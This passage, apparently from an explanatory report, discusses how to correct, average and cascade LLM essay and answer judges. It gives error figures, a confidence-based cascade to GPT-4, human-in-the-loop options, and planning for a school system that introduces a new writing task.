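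The simplest correction is to have people score a few essays and shift all the judge's scores by the average difference between their scores and the judge's. This reduced the judges' typical error (root mean squared error) from 191 points to 167 with 10 scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 essays, which also corrects the spread of the scores, reduced it to 154. A more flexible method gave 178, because it fitted noise in the small sample.

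More human scores would hardly have helped, because the remaining error comes from how the judges rank the essays. If human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and correlate with the judge's at $r$, the best possible straight line leaves an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2} \approx 180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.515^2} \approx 154$$

So the corrected judges had already reached the limit. Giving every essay the average score would leave an error of 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the corrected ones did only moderately better. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the human scores, since each essay had only one.

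Correction helps most when a judge applies a pass mark, but it may not help enough. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Correction with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass/fail decisions alone. He added these correction tests after registering his main plan, so they are exploratory.

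A correction also applies only to the rubric it was made for. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays, some judges' severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations.

### Averaging several judges

Asking the same judge several times makes its score steadier but not much more accurate, because it repeats the same mistakes. Averaging different judges can cancel mistakes that they don't share. If $V_s$ is the variance in scores that all the judges have in common and $V_o$ is the variance peculiar to one judge's view of each essay, averaging $k$ judges changes the correlation with human scores from $r$ to about

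$$r\sqrt{\frac{V_s + V_o}{V_s + V_o/k}}$$

Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays give about 14,550 for $V_s$ and 4,340 for $V_o$. Averaging all 12 judges would raise the correlation from about 0.52 to about 0.58, and adding more similar judges, however many, would raise it only to 0.59. The judges mostly agree with one another about which essays are good, even where they disagree with people.

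Averaging trained judges also gives a small gain. Choi and colleagues averaged four copies trained on different samples of the same essays, which raised QWK from 0.610 to 0.622 in the 32 + 32 test and from 0.726 to 0.737 with the full training set.

### The cascade: passing doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned judges are narrow classifiers, but proposed using them in a cascade with GPT-4. The fine-tuned judge first judges every pair of chatbot answers, then GPT-4 rejudges the half where the first judge's confidence was lowest.

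A program reads the confidence from the probabilities behind the verdict. Each time the judge produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program measures how spread out these probabilities are, using their entropy averaged over the $T$ tokens of the verdict:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Lower entropy means the judge is more confident. The entropy is 0.20 when the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, and 0.69 when it gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The program then subtracts the entropy of the same model before fine-tuning. The difference shows how much confidence the judge gained from training, which should be greatest on texts like those in its training data. The program ranks the pairs by this difference and sends the half where the judge gained less confidence to GPT-4, whose verdict replaces the judge's.

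The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for two trained judges, alone and in the cascade, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Test | JudgeLM | JudgeLM with GPT-4 | Auto-J | Auto-J with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3 | 54.1 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
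| Choosing the safer answer | 82.8 | 96.4 | 72.8 | 93.9 | 98.8 |
| Average | 69.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

The cascade comes within two points of GPT-4's average for half of GPT-4's fees, plus the cost of running the trained judge.

The trained judge's confident mistakes go uncorrected because only its low-confidence pairs are sent to GPT-4. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the pairs in its confident half, so these mistakes made up about 10% of all pairs. The other figures imply that JudgeLM was right on about 57% of the doubtful half and GPT-4 on about 70%. GPT-4 would have scored about 81% on the confident half, so sending it those pairs too would have improved accuracy only slightly.

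The risk is greater with misleading text. JudgeLM and Auto-J picked the polished wrong answer in most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. If they were confident in those verdicts, the cascade would keep them, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it on LLMBar. A user can look for such errors by having GPT-4 or a person recheck a random sample of the confident verdicts.

For student essays on a familiar task, the cascade could make grading worse, because the trained judge is usually better than the prompted one. Passing doubtful essays to people makes more sense, and Huang and colleagues suggest this as future work.

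### Combinations that involve people

A trained judge can indicate uncertainty by giving a set of possible scores instead of one. *Beyond the Score* (2025) calibrated fine-tuned judges so that these sets contain the human score at a chosen rate. With a Llama model, the sets averaged about 2.7 scores on an 11-level ASAP scale and fewer than two on TOEFL11's three levels. Teachers who reread every ASAP essay with more than one possible score would probably reread most of the essays. Rereading only those whose possible scores fall on both sides of the pass mark would take less time and catch the errors that matter most to pupils.

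Kim and colleagues combined the two kinds of judge for short answers. GPT-4.1 listed up to 15 points that pupils made in answering a question. A smaller prompted model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked whether each answer contained each point fully, partly or not at all, and a regression trained on human scores turned those marks into a grade. The average QWK was 0.72, well above that of GPT-4.1 prompted with examples. The fine-tuned models scored slightly higher, but with the combined method a teacher who sees a wrong mark can change it and recalculate the grade.

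They also replaced the commercial model in the marking step with Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 answer-point pairs marked by OpenAI's o4-mini. Training raised the system's QWK from 0.58 to 0.71. A school could then grade later answers without sending them to a commercial service. The method may not suit essays, which are harder to break into points.

### A school system that changes its writing task

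Suppose pupils in a school system write 20,000 essays on one task and trained raters score 2,000 of them. The system can use 1,200 of the scored essays to train a judge, 400 to choose the best version and 400 for a final test. That is about as much data as in the last row of Choi and colleagues' table, so a trained judge is a good choice for the other 18,000. If pupils had written only 2,000 essays, a judge would not be needed because the raters would have scored them all.

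Next year the system sets a new task with the same rubric. Reusing the old judge is plausible if the task is another opinion essay, but risky if it is a story. Gayed's judge worked on new topics, but only within one kind of opinion essay. The ASAP judges lost 0.06 to 0.13 in QWK on a new task even though they were trained on seven others, and the old judge was trained on only one.

Another option is to train a new judge on essays from the new task. Adding the old essays may not help. Choi and colleagues found that essays from other tasks helped when there were 16 or 32 per task, but lowered QWK by about 0.04 when there were 128. Jin and colleagues, who had far more essays per task, found that training one judge on all eight tasks lowered QWK by less than 0.005. The safest course is to train with and without the old essays and compare.

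A prompted judge needs fewer new scores. The system can use the old essays to choose a model and instructions, but it should correct the scale again for the new task.

However the judge is built, raters need to score a sample of essays that wasn't used to set it up. For example, *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) tested a prompted judge on 500 essays per grade from a US state's interim assessment, each scored by two trained raters. If a judge gets 10% of pass decisions wrong, a random sample of 500 essays will measure that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 6.

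| Choice for the new task | New scores to set it up | Checks against fresh human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old trained judge | none | about 500 essays before releasing grades |
| Train a new judge | about 250 | about 500 other essays |
| Prompt a frontier model and correct its scale | 30 to 100 | about 500 other essays; another correction if the model changes |
| Trained judge, with teachers rereading doubtful essays | none or about 250 | about 500 essays, including many that the judge was confident about |

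For the prompted judge, the system should also keep a fixed set of essays and rescore them whenever the provider changes the model. In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts in the scoring scale at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Rescoring can reveal a shift without new human ratings, but correcting it requires human scores for some of those essays.

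Because every option needs the 500 fresh scores, the system can collect them first and test both the old trained judge and a prompted one on them. It needs to pay for another 250 scores and a new judge only if neither is accurate enough. The test should cover average severity, errors around the pass mark and differences between groups of pupils, since a single QWK figure can hide problems in all three.
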